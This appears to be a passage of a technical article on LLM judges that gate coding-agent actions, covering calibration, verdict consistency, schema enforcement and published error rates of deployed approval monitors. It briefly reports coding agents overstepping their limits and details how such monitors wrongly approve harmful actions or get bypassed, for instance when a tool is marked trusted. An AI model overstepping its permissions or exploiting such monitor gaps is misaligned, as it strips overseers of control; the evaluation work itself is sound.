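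Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, partly on a safety task. Three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters reasoned about whether a user's prompt was safe, or answered common-sense questions. Across 64 sampled answers per question, the models gave 94.6% to 99.9% of their final decisions a probability above 0.99, whether right or wrong.

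They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different prompt, where it had reached the opposite label. The safety verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new verdict again had a probability close to 1. The probability therefore reflects how clearly the preceding text points to a label, and is little evidence of whether the label is right.

*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing the same models with different amounts of reasoning. Three models rated emotions on a scale. They put nearly all the probability on one rating when reasoning was on, and spread it across more ratings with little or no reasoning.

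This explanation leaves parts of Qi and colleagues' result unclear. Their published prompt asks for "final_answer and analysis as JSON", so the model may not have written the analysis first, where it could affect the answer's probability. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities also did much better on the company's own data, where AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.995 across seven questions. Some of the highest values are based on very few errors. For example, the judge was right 98.7% of the time about whether a text made claims about a person, which means about six errors in 476 texts.

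Saturated scores can also still be useful, because AUROC depends only on their order. In Cook and Song's test, Gemma 4 31B had an ECE of 0.190 with constrained JSON, barely below the 0.198 it would have had if every probability were 1. Its probabilities must have been close to 1 on most items, yet its AUROC was 0.776. An answer scored 0.9999 can still be more likely to be correct than one scored 0.999, provided the software stores enough digits to distinguish them.

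### Looking for trouble in the rationale

If the uncertainty lies in the rationale, the software can look for it there. Qi and colleagues' method, VERDI, takes three signals from text the judge has already written, so it needs no extra call:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of steps with a conclusion that agree with the final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of checked claims on the majority side. It is 1 when all point the same way and about 0.5 when they are evenly split.
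- Evidence grounding is the share of quotations that the software can find in the source, with longer ones counting more.

A small statistical model combines these with simpler counts, such as the length of the analysis, the number of hedging words like "however", and the number of negations. It learns the weights from verdicts that people have marked right or wrong. With GPT-4.1-mini, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.72 on the summaries, 0.74 on the general claims and 0.91 on the scientific claims. For the three Qwen3.5 models it ranged from 0.56 to 0.70.

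The company also tested how well the score could direct human review. GPT-5.4-mini judged texts about job seekers on three questions, and the software flagged the verdicts with the lowest scores:

| Question | Verdicts flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the résumé supports the claims | 17.6% | 71.1% |
| Whether details match the source | 22.9% | 87.7% |
| Whether the skills mentioned are relevant | 22.2% | 79.3% |

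On the second question, the judge made about 77 errors in 473 verdicts. A person who checked the 108 flagged verdicts would find about 68 of those errors, compared with about 18 if they checked 108 verdicts at random. The researchers used a cutoff that balances caught errors against false alarms. If they chose it using the same verdicts, the results may be worse on new texts.

On the company's data for GPT-4.1-mini, the simple counts had an AUROC of 0.843 without the three signals, compared with 0.715 for the signals without the counts. The counts didn't carry over to other tasks, though alignment carried over better. A judge's reasons can also consistently support a wrong verdict. On the general claims, 59% of the errors had an alignment of at least 0.8.

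Alignment is a poor measure for a judge that blocks on a single flag. Suppose a deletion passes nine criteria but fails the tenth because it would destroy the only copy. "Deny" is the right verdict, but only one step in ten agrees with it. The same problem appears in an example in the paper, where the judge verifies two claims, finds a third fabricated and correctly answers "no". By the definition, one step in three agrees with that verdict, but the paper counts two. A deletion judge with vetoes would need a different measure, such as whether the verdict follows from the rule.

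The rationale contains other signals too. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) finds that the pattern of token-by-token uncertainty in the reasoning predicts whether answers to math and logic problems are correct.

### Asking again

Another approach removes the verdict and asks the model for it again, based on the finished reasoning. In an algebra example from *TrAC* (2026), the reasoning ends with x − 2 = 8 and the model answers 8. That answer can have a high token probability because the number 8 has just appeared. When asked again, the model answers 10 with high confidence, and the mismatch reveals the error.

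This could catch a deletion judge that notes the missing backup and then approves. It wouldn't catch one that wrongly reports a backup, because the second verdict would probably repeat the mistake. P(True) has the same weakness if the software shows the judge its rationale along with the verdict. Cook and Song's models wrote no rationale, so errors in one couldn't affect P(True).

A different model may judge an output more independently than the model that wrote it. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) tests a method that sends an output to GPT-4.1-mini in five parallel calls with different instructions and averages the scores. Goh and Mueller's company, Cleanlab, offers the method to businesses. On four tasks, mostly extracting facts from documents, it detected errors in five models' outputs better than the alternatives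 tested. Token probabilities worked well for some models and badly for others.

However, their token score averages over the whole JSON object. Braces and field names are highly predictable, so they can keep the average high even when one value has a low probability. For a judge, the software should use only the probability of the verdict value.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it produces each token. A linear probe is a formula that weights these numbers to predict whether the model's verdict is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on judges that reason before choosing the better of two answers. They trained the probes on about 23,000 examples to minimize the Brier score.

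The probes were well calibrated. On questions with checkable answers, the probe for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.025, compared with 0.131 for a confidence field and 0.202 for agreement among ten samples. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark that the probes hadn't been trained on, the probe's ECE was 0.077, compared with 0.145 for the confidence field and 0.224 for sample agreement. On the easier RewardBench, most probes did worse than the confidence field because their scores were too cautious for judges that were usually right.

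Discrimination was much weaker. On JudgeBench, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges and was the best score for five of them. The AUROC for token probabilities ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, which fits the other evidence on judges that reason first. Even a well-calibrated probe gives almost no help in choosing which verdicts to check if its AUROC is 0.52.

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compared a probe with the yes-or-no token probability from the same call. Three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved math problems and then judged their own solutions. If a person could review only 5% of the answers, choosing those the probe scored lowest would find more errors than choosing those with the lowest score from the token probability. The probe's advantage ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points across all six combinations of model and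 dataset.

The comparison also shows a limit of AUROC. Let $R(m)$ be the share of all errors found by reviewing the lowest-scoring fraction $m$ of answers, and $\pi$ the share of answers that are wrong. Then

$$\int_0^1 R(m)\, dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{AUROC}$$

AUROC therefore averages over every possible amount of review, including 80% or 90%, which few developers could manage. In one setting, Gulati and Wunder couldn't establish any difference in AUROC between the probe and the token probability, but when 5% of verdicts were reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

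Every probe got worse when moved to the other math dataset, although the numerical precision and the length limit changed at the same time. Probes also require access to hidden states, which in practice means an open-weight model. The developer may have to retrain the probes whenever the judge changes.

### What training does to confidence

Developers often train a judge with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for right final answers. Yaldiz and colleagues compared this with supervised training, in which the model learns to give the correct label directly. They trained each model on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, then also tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These are averages over the three Qwen3 models:

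| Training | Accuracy, OpenAI data | ECE, OpenAI data | Accuracy, XSTest | ECE, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.193 | 79.8% | 0.189 |
| Supervised, label only | 86.5% | 0.042 | 83.0% | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.113 | 84.6% | 0.153 |
| Reinforcement learning with a confidence term | 88.9% | 0.076 | 85.4% | 0.103 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) almost equaled its error rate on both datasets, as it would if the judge had assigned full confidence to every verdict. ECE fell with training mainly because the judge made fewer errors. Reinforcement learning couldn't select better-calibrated answers because the untrained models produced almost none.

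Models with supervised training were much better calibrated, but they answered without reasoning, so some of the difference may come from the missing rationale rather than the type of training.

The method in the last row adds a training term that acts only on the verdict token. When the sampled verdict is right, training pushes its probability toward 1. When it is wrong, training pushes the probabilities toward 0.5 each for "safe" and "unsafe". It stops there because pushing further would make the verdict contradict the reasoning. The term reduced ECE by about a third without lowering average accuracy. Confidence also spread over a wider range and followed accuracy more closely, so the improvement didn't come from giving every verdict the same moderate score.

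### Which providers reveal token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities, but commercial providers offer them for only some models. Qi and colleagues report that in March 2026, Anthropic provided none for any Claude model. OpenAI's reasoning models didn't return them while reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 returned them only with reasoning set to "none". Goh and Mueller couldn't get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, but the emotion study obtained them for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Providers can change this at any time, so a developer would need to check the current documentation.

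Losing access to token probabilities may matter little for a judge that reasons first, since they would likely be close to 1. It matters more for a judge that gives a bare label, because token probabilities were the best signal Cook and Song found in that case. A developer without access to them can still use a confidence field, a second call or the rationale.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts raw scores into more accurate confidence levels, using verdicts that people have marked right or wrong. A common method is temperature scaling, which needs only one number, $T$. For a judge with two labels, it turns a probability $p$ into

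$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}} \qquad \text{where} \quad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Temperature scaling with $T = 5$ turns probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 into 0.71, 0.80 and 0.86. The new scores are well calibrated if the judge is right about that often at each level. This might help Gemma 4 31B, whose scores are bunched near 1 but still in a useful order. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to help, but they didn't test it.

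Gulati and Wunder point out that any strictly increasing conversion keeps the scores in the same order and so selects the same answers for review. It therefore can't raise AUROC or catch more errors with the same number of checks. Temperature scaling also leaves every verdict unchanged. For GPT-4.1-mini on the general claims, where the AUROC was 0.52, at best it could give nearly every verdict about the same confidence.

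When a confidence score has an AUROC well below 0.5, treating high confidence as a warning can be useful, but a developer would need labeled verdicts from the actual task before relying on this. Qwen3.5-27B's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.325 on the news summaries, so reversing them would give 0.675, slightly better than the 0.637 from VERDI. On the general claims, reversing them would give only 0.521.

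A single conversion for all verdicts can also hide a difference between approvals and denials. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 0.9 confidence, half of them approvals. If 40 of the approvals and all 50 denials are right, the judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but one approval in five is wrong. The deletion judge's developer should check the two verdicts separately and, with enough labeled cases, fit a conversion for each. Separate conversions can reorder approvals relative to denials, so they may improve overall discrimination, but they can't improve the ranking within the approvals.

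The conversion also holds only for the conditions in which the developer fitted it. If harmful deletions become more common, an approval at the same score is more likely to be wrong. Changing the schema can also make the conversion inaccurate. A developer who moves the reason before the decision should fit the conversion again, because a probability of 0.99 means something different once the judge has written its reasons.

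## Does structure make verdicts more consistent, and how can one tell?

The deletion judge could be inconsistent in four ways. It could approve a deletion and then deny it when the software sends an identical request. It could approve a command when the schema requires a decision, but rate the same command's risk 9 out of 10 when the schema requires a number. It could change its verdict when someone rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning. It could sometimes fail to return a verdict that the software can read.

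Enforcing a schema largely solves the last problem, but there is little evidence that it helps with the other three. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, by returning the same wrong verdict every time. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a judge as robust to a change, such as swapping the order of two answers, only if its verdicts before and after the change are both right.

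### Repeated calls

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested repeated calls under settings that should favor stable verdicts: temperature 0, an unchanged model version and an enforced format that allowed only A, B or tie. Four judge models compared pairs of chatbot answers, judging each pair ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's flips came from a minority of close comparisons. Among comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight was unstable. Flips were also unevenly spread in Yagubyan's test at temperature 1, where GPT-4o-mini's flip rate ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on others.

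A schema has no obvious way to prevent these flips. Masking preserves the odds between two single-token labels, so a judge almost evenly split between "approve" and "deny" stays that way, and a tiny rounding difference can still decide the verdict. But Ayyagari didn't run the same comparisons with and without enforcement, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Flips matter more for a deletion judge than for a leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flips mostly averaged out, so it ranked the same models at the top in all ten runs. But software acts on each deletion verdict separately, so a wrong denial doesn't offset a wrong approval.

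Biskupski and Kleber measured repeatability mainly on harmful content and requested JSON output in the prompt. They ran twelve judges five times at temperature 0, and agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every judge and prompt. Small models such as Gemma 2 9B were more repeatable than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the most accurate.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of repeatable errors. Models read a nondisclosure agreement and judged whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The study sent twelve identical requests about each of 30 contracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave each contract the same label all twelve times, and five of those labels were wrong. A majority vote can't correct such errors. On another 93 contracts, voting over three calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −1.0 and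 +0.4 points.

### The same question in a different format

The contract study also tested whether the order of the requested answers matters. The models saw 17 statements about a contract and returned a label for each as JSON. The researchers changed only whether the prompt asked for one chosen label first or last, and ran each version three times on 30 contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of its 90 answers for that label when it moved from first to last. Twelve answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so accuracy fell from 88% to 77%.

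With only 30 contracts, the true drop could plausibly be from 1 to 23 points. Some of the changes may also be random, since Haiku changed 5% of its labels on a separate set of contracts when the researchers repeated the request.

In one contract, the chosen statement was that the receiving party may share some confidential information with some of its employees. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly labeled this "not mentioned" when asked for its label first, but "contradiction" when asked for it last. Yet the label was fifteenth in both outputs, because Terra's labels always came back sorted alphabetically by identifier. If the model also wrote them in that order, the label's position can't explain the change. The new instruction might explain it, but so might chance, since Terra also changed some answers when given an identical request.

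*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) gives an example in which the type of answer changes from a rating to a yes or no. Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, since 3 is the midpoint, but software that accepts a 3 would act on them differently.

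Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause of the inconsistency inside five open-weight models by altering parts of the network and measuring how the answers changed. Ratings and yes-or-no labels shared a set of components in the middle and late layers. Separate components near the end then turned the judgment into a number or a word. They conclude that the inconsistency arises mainly in this last step. If so, a developer might fix some disagreements by changing the labels or the scale, without improving the underlying judgment. But these models answered without a written rationale, so the result may not apply to a judge that writes different reasons in each format.

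### The same policy in different words

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how the wording of a policy affects safety verdicts. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a six-point safety policy, then answered safe or unsafe. The researchers had another model rewrite the policy in three ways, by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. For example, a ban on sharing private information without authorization became a rule that allows sharing with authorization and otherwise forbids it. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

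The first column of figures shows how often two calls with the identical policy disagreed, in percent. The others show how many percentage points each rewrite added to that rate:

| Judge | Identical policy | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | +3.5 | +1.1 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +9.1 |
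| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | +10.4 | +5.8 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Moving the exceptions added 6 to 9 points for three of the five judges. The abstract gives 9.1% as the largest effect of any rewrite, but the 10.4% for Gemini is larger. The rewrites did not affect GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five, but it still gave different verdicts on 6.3% of identical calls.

In one case, an agent had republished copyrighted text from a public-health website. DeepSeek judged this safe in all three calls with the original policy, which matched the human labels. When the policy was reworded with synonyms or listed its exceptions first, DeepSeek answered "unsafe" and gave copyright as the reason. Some rewrites may have changed the policy's meaning slightly, though. One published example replaces "authorization" with "consent", which isn't always the same thing.

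Weng and colleagues also compared a strict policy with a lenient one. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, all but one of them from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly follow the policy. For every judge, this switch had at least three times the effect of any cosmetic rewrite, although the paper describes the reactions to real and cosmetic changes as having "comparable strength".

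It also rates GPT-5.6 Sol as "fragile" because 31% of its flips were on clear-cut cases with a reworded policy. Since rewording caused no more flips than repeating the same call, those flips may just be random variation.

Which judge is most sensitive to rewrites also depends on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini changed least when the first policy was rewritten and most when a second one was. Developers therefore need to test a judge with the policy they will use.

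None of these judges had an enforced schema, partly because providers support enforcement unequally. With Gemini 3 Flash, the JSON-mode setting produced ordinary prose without an error, so turning on enforcement would have left some judges unconstrained. Weng and colleagues also wanted to test judges as they are used in the benchmarks that supplied the records, which ask for a format in the prompt and parse the reply. The results therefore can't show whether enforcement would reduce the flips.

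### When no usable verdict arrives

Unreadable verdicts also made that study's result for one judge uncertain. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed JSON so often that 55 of its 300 records had no usable baseline. Of the 735 comparisons left for the three rewrites, 153 had no readable verdict. The average effect is 7.6 points if these are left out and 26.6 if each is counted as a flip.

In one of Ayyagari's early tests, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts couldn't be parsed, so the main experiment used an enforced format.

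Biskupski and Kleber used inoffensive items to compare four verdict formats, so that no model would refuse. When the judges later saw harmful content, several models sometimes refused to judge it, most of all Llama 3.3 70B. Content filters blocked so many inputs that the researchers had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, most judges with up to 32 billion parameters returned well-formed output for only 74% to 85% of jailbreak records. A format test on harmless items can therefore miss failures on harmful ones, which matter most for judging risk. Enforcing a format prevents malformed output, but a model can still refuse to give a verdict.

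*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) examined failures in more detail by having nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answer questions about documents, with the schema stated only in the prompt. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and 60% of the failures were JSON inside a Markdown code block, which a strict parser rejects. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 640 of these 681 cases, so the percentage is weak evidence of how other models fail.

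Removing the code-block markers made only 48% of the wrapped outputs valid. The rest broke another rule, usually a limit on the length of a text field. A deletion judge that returns a one-word decision has fewer rules to break, but the reason it gives could still be too long.

The software retried failed outputs up to three times and included the error message in each new request. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed, but retries produced a valid output in 451 cases. When an output was wrapped, the error message mentioned only invalid JSON, so the model received no error about the excess length until a later attempt.

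### How retries and dropped failures change the score

Suppose a developer tests the deletion judge on 100 harmful deletions. It denies 72, approves 8 and returns no readable verdict for 20. The false approval rate depends on what happens to those 20:

| Treatment of the 20 failures | False approvals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the score | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| Block the command | 8 of 100 | 8% |
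| Run the command | 28 of 100 | 28% |
| Retry until valid, with half then approved | 18 of 100 | 18% |

Leaving failures out can also make a comparison of formats unfair. If a prompted format fails mostly on hard items, it is scored on an easier set than an enforced schema, which is scored on all 100. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this by treating invalid output as a fourth outcome alongside A, B and tie, and by retrying only when the service returns nothing.

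Like masking, retries can hide how rarely a judge gives a verdict. Suppose the judge approves in 9% of attempts, denies in 1%, and otherwise writes that it needs more information. If the software repeats the request until it gets a verdict, it ends up with an approval 90% of the time. The approval itself doesn't show how many attempts it took, so the software should log every attempt as well as the verdict it used.

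The score should match what the software will do when no verdict arrives. If the software blocks the command, a failure on a harmless deletion counts as a false block. The developer should also report how many first attempts failed, since retries take time even when they work.

### Comparing two formats on the same items

A developer can test the effect of a format by running the same items through two versions that differ in one respect:

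| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The same call twice | Random variation |
| The same prompt with and without enforcement | Blocking of invalid tokens |
| The same fields in a different order | Writing the reason before the verdict |
| The same fields with different names or descriptions | Wording of the schema |
| The same schema with and without free reasoning first | Room to reason |

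Some services add instructions when a schema is turned on, so on those services the second comparison also includes the effect of the instructions. Gondara and colleagues recommend reporting the exact format and the rule for choosing tokens, so that others can tell what was compared.

Many verdicts can change without affecting average accuracy much. In one comparison in the contract study, GPT-5.6 Terra changed seven of 90 answers, but its accuracy stayed the same because three became right and three became wrong. The developer should therefore count the items on which only one format is right.

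Here is an invented result for 400 deletions:

| | Format B right | Format B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Format A right** | 330 | 18 |
| **Format A wrong** | 6 | 46 |

Format A is right on 348 items, or 87%, and format B on 336, or 84%. The 376 items on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to choose between them. If the formats were equally accurate, each of the other 24 items would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6:

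$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.023$$

A difference this large would be fairly unlikely if the formats were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for A's advantage runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points, so the true gain could be tiny.

Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of items would give a p-value of about 0.23, because it ignores that both formats judged the same easy and hard cases. The p-value also depends on the number of disagreements. If A alone were right on 120 items and B alone on 108, A would still lead by 3 points, but p would be about 0.47.

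Random flips between identical calls don't favor either format, but they add disagreements that make a real difference harder to detect. Running each format several times per item and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise. Repeated calls don't add new items, though, so three runs on 400 deletions still give a sample size of 400.

Trying many formats also raises the chance of a false discovery. If a developer tests ten alternatives that are exactly as good as the current format, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05. A promising format therefore needs a second test on new items.

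### Testing harmful and harmless items separately

Suppose that 300 of the 400 deletions were harmless and 100 were harmful. The 24 disagreements might divide like this:

| Items | Only A right | Only B right | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmless | 17 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 100 harmful | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| All 400 | 18 | 6 | 0.023 |

Format A is more accurate only because it wrongly blocks 16 fewer harmless deletions. It also wrongly approves four more harmful ones, so it may be the more dangerous choice.

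The high p-value for harmful items doesn't show that the formats are equally safe. With six disagreements, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only if all six favored the same format. To settle the question, the developer needs more harmful items, which can be hard to find. Anthropic's sample of real cases in which its coding agent overstepped contained only 52.

Even a perfect score leaves room for error. If the judge wrongly approves a share $r$ of harmful deletions, the chance that it makes no such error on 100 independent items is $(1-r)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

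$$(1-r)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A judge that falsely approves none of 100 harmful items could still have a true error rate of about 3% on such items. Bringing that upper limit below 1% would require 299 harmful items with no false approvals, and bringing it below 0.1% would require about 3,000.

These limits apply only to deletions like those in the test. If the 100 harmful items are ten deletions, each worded ten ways, they provide much less evidence than 100 separate cases. The test also can't rule out a higher error rate on a type of harm it doesn't include.

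## What follows when the verdict is an approval?

When the deletion judge outputs "approve", the command runs, usually before anyone has read it. A wrong approval can destroy the only copy of `results_old`, while a wrong denial means the agent has to try again. Developers of coding agents have had to decide what such a judge outputs, in what order, and what the software does with the answer.

### How deployed approval judges work

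In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent uses fixed rules to allow most actions, such as file searches and edits inside the project, without sending them to a judge. The rest go to the two-stage check, which first outputs one token and reasons only if that token is "block". According to Anthropic, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. A version that received only the commands had the lowest false approval rate, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

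OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. A second model reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

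The code for the reviewer's first version is public, under the title *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*. Its prompt asks for a risk level, a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence, in that order, with no decision field. The software ignores the risk level and approves any action that scores below 80, so an action rated "high" with a score of 75 would run. The score comes before the rationale, so only the model's hidden reasoning can inform the score. The reviewer can also inspect files before it answers, which would let a deletion judge look for a backup. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, later versions report an explicit status and a rating of how far the user authorized the action.

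*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source system that checks each action against 170 rules and can consult a model when the rules leave the answer unclear. The verdict can be allow, warn, block or review, and an action with a warning still runs. In its JSON, the model gives a risk level and a verdict first, then its confidence, one or two sentences of reasoning, and ratings of five kinds of risk, including how reversible the action is. The model therefore gives its verdict before it has written its reasoning or rated reversibility. Putting the verdict last would add no delay, because the model would write the same amount of text, but Yang didn't test that order.

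The judge in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has less power because it only decides whether a person must approve an action (*strands.vended_interventions.hitl.classifier*). A developer can also let users mark a tool as trusted, which turns the judge off for that tool for the rest of the session (*strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl*). If a user trusted the deletion tool after one harmless cleanup, the judge would not check the next deletion. The documentation doesn't give the order of the judge's fields or its error rates.

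### Measured error rates

The other three have published error rates, in percent:

| Judge | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one-token stage alone | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4 | 17 |
| OpenAI's reviewer | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| AgentTrust, rules and model | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the systems, because each developer tested on different actions. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of user-approved actions that its system denied, though some of those actions may have deserved a denial, and its 9.7% comes from synthetic cases. Yang wrote new rules after seeing which test items the old ones missed, which inflates the new rules' score. AgentTrust's first column also includes harmless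 actions that only got a warning.

Adding a model to the AgentTrust rules cut false approvals from 22 to 1 of 344 dangerous actions and raised false blocks from 4 to 9 of 188 safe ones. Yet overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.5%. The test set has more dangerous actions than safe ones, which contradicts Yang's explanation that accuracy fell because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones. Total errors rose from 29 to 60, and only 10 of the 60 were false approvals or false blocks. The other 50 must be confusions between degrees of caution, such as a block where the label called for a warning. Accuracy across the four possible verdicts counts these the same as approving a dangerous action.

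The alternative to a judge is often a person clicking "approve". Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt per session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

### The same orders with and without enforcement

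None of these results compares two formats for the same judge. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of enforcement. In it, four open-weight models took restaurant orders, answering each request with a JSON object whose status was "accepted", "needs clarification" or "rejected for safety". An acceptance counted as unsafe if the order conflicted with a stated allergy or diet, or contained an item or change the restaurant didn't offer. One customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries," and Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted the order in valid JSON.

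The models processed 300 orders at temperature 0, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the same prompt and an enforced schema. The table shows percentages of all orders:

| Model | Unsafe acceptances, prompted → enforced | Right status, prompted → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 → 0.0 | 98.0 → 98.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0 → 14.3 | 78.7 → 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3 → 8.3 | 74.3 → 69.7 |
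| Gemma 2 2B | 45.0 → 41.7 | 60.0 → 61.0 |

For the two larger models, unsafe acceptances changed by one order for one and two orders for the other. The drops for the two small models are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 and p = 0.013). The larger models already produced valid objects every time, so the mask had almost nothing to block, whereas Llama followed the schema in only 69% of its prompted outputs.

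The percentages understate the problem, because the models should have declined only 120 of the 300 orders. Overall, the four models accepted 43% of those 120 with the prompted format and 39% with the enforced schema. Gemma accepted at least 117 of them in each format. Most of Gemma's improvement came from orders that it was right to accept, provided the allergen was left out.

Llama made 15 fewer unsafe acceptances under the schema, but it also gave the right status on 14 fewer orders. So it must have made about 30 more errors of other kinds, either declining good orders or confusing clarification with rejection. Enforcing the schema may have made Llama less likely to approve orders in general without making it better at detecting conflicts.

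These effects may be larger or smaller for a deletion judge, because the models were writing the orders themselves rather than judging another agent's action, and Li used one prompt and a small invented menu.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Judge A blocks 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Judge B blocks 85% and 1%, respectively.

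| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 10 | 15 |
| False blocks | 198 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 98.9% |

A developer who chose by accuracy would pick B, which lets through half as many harmful actions again.

B isn't necessarily the wrong choice. It avoids 99 false blocks at the price of five more false approvals, so it's better if one false approval does less damage than 99/5, or about 20, false blocks. In general, let $\pi$ be the share of actions that are harmful. If switching judges lowers the false block rate by $\Delta_b$ and raises the false approval rate by $\Delta_a$, the switch pays off when a false approval costs fewer false blocks than

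$$K = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\Delta_b}{\Delta_a}$$

The same formula applies to the published error rates, if they hold for the developer's own actions:

| Change that lowers false blocks | $K$ if 1 in 100 is harmful | $K$ if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing judge A with judge B | 20 | 200 |
| Adding Anthropic's second stage | 77 | 780 |
| Removing the model from AgentTrust | 44 | 440 |

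The rarer harmful actions are among those that reach the judge, the more damage a false approval must do to justify a strict judge. OpenAI's reviewer denied seven of 720 requests, which suggests that about 1% were harmful, if most of its denials were right and it approved few harmful requests.

Putting a low-compute filter in front of the judge also reduces the number of harmless actions it wrongly blocks. If only 720 of the 10,000 actions reach judge A, including all 100 harmful ones, it wrongly blocks 2% of the 620 harmless actions, or about 12 instead of 198. It still approves 10 harmful ones. This only works if the filter doesn't let harmful actions bypass the judge.

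When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent receives the denial and usually finds another way, so Anthropic estimates that most false blocks lead to only one retry. But after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. On average, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false block rate of 8.5%, and after 5,000 at 0.4%. Fewer interruptions are a practical reason for the second stage, even though it approves more harmful actions.

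### Setting the approval threshold

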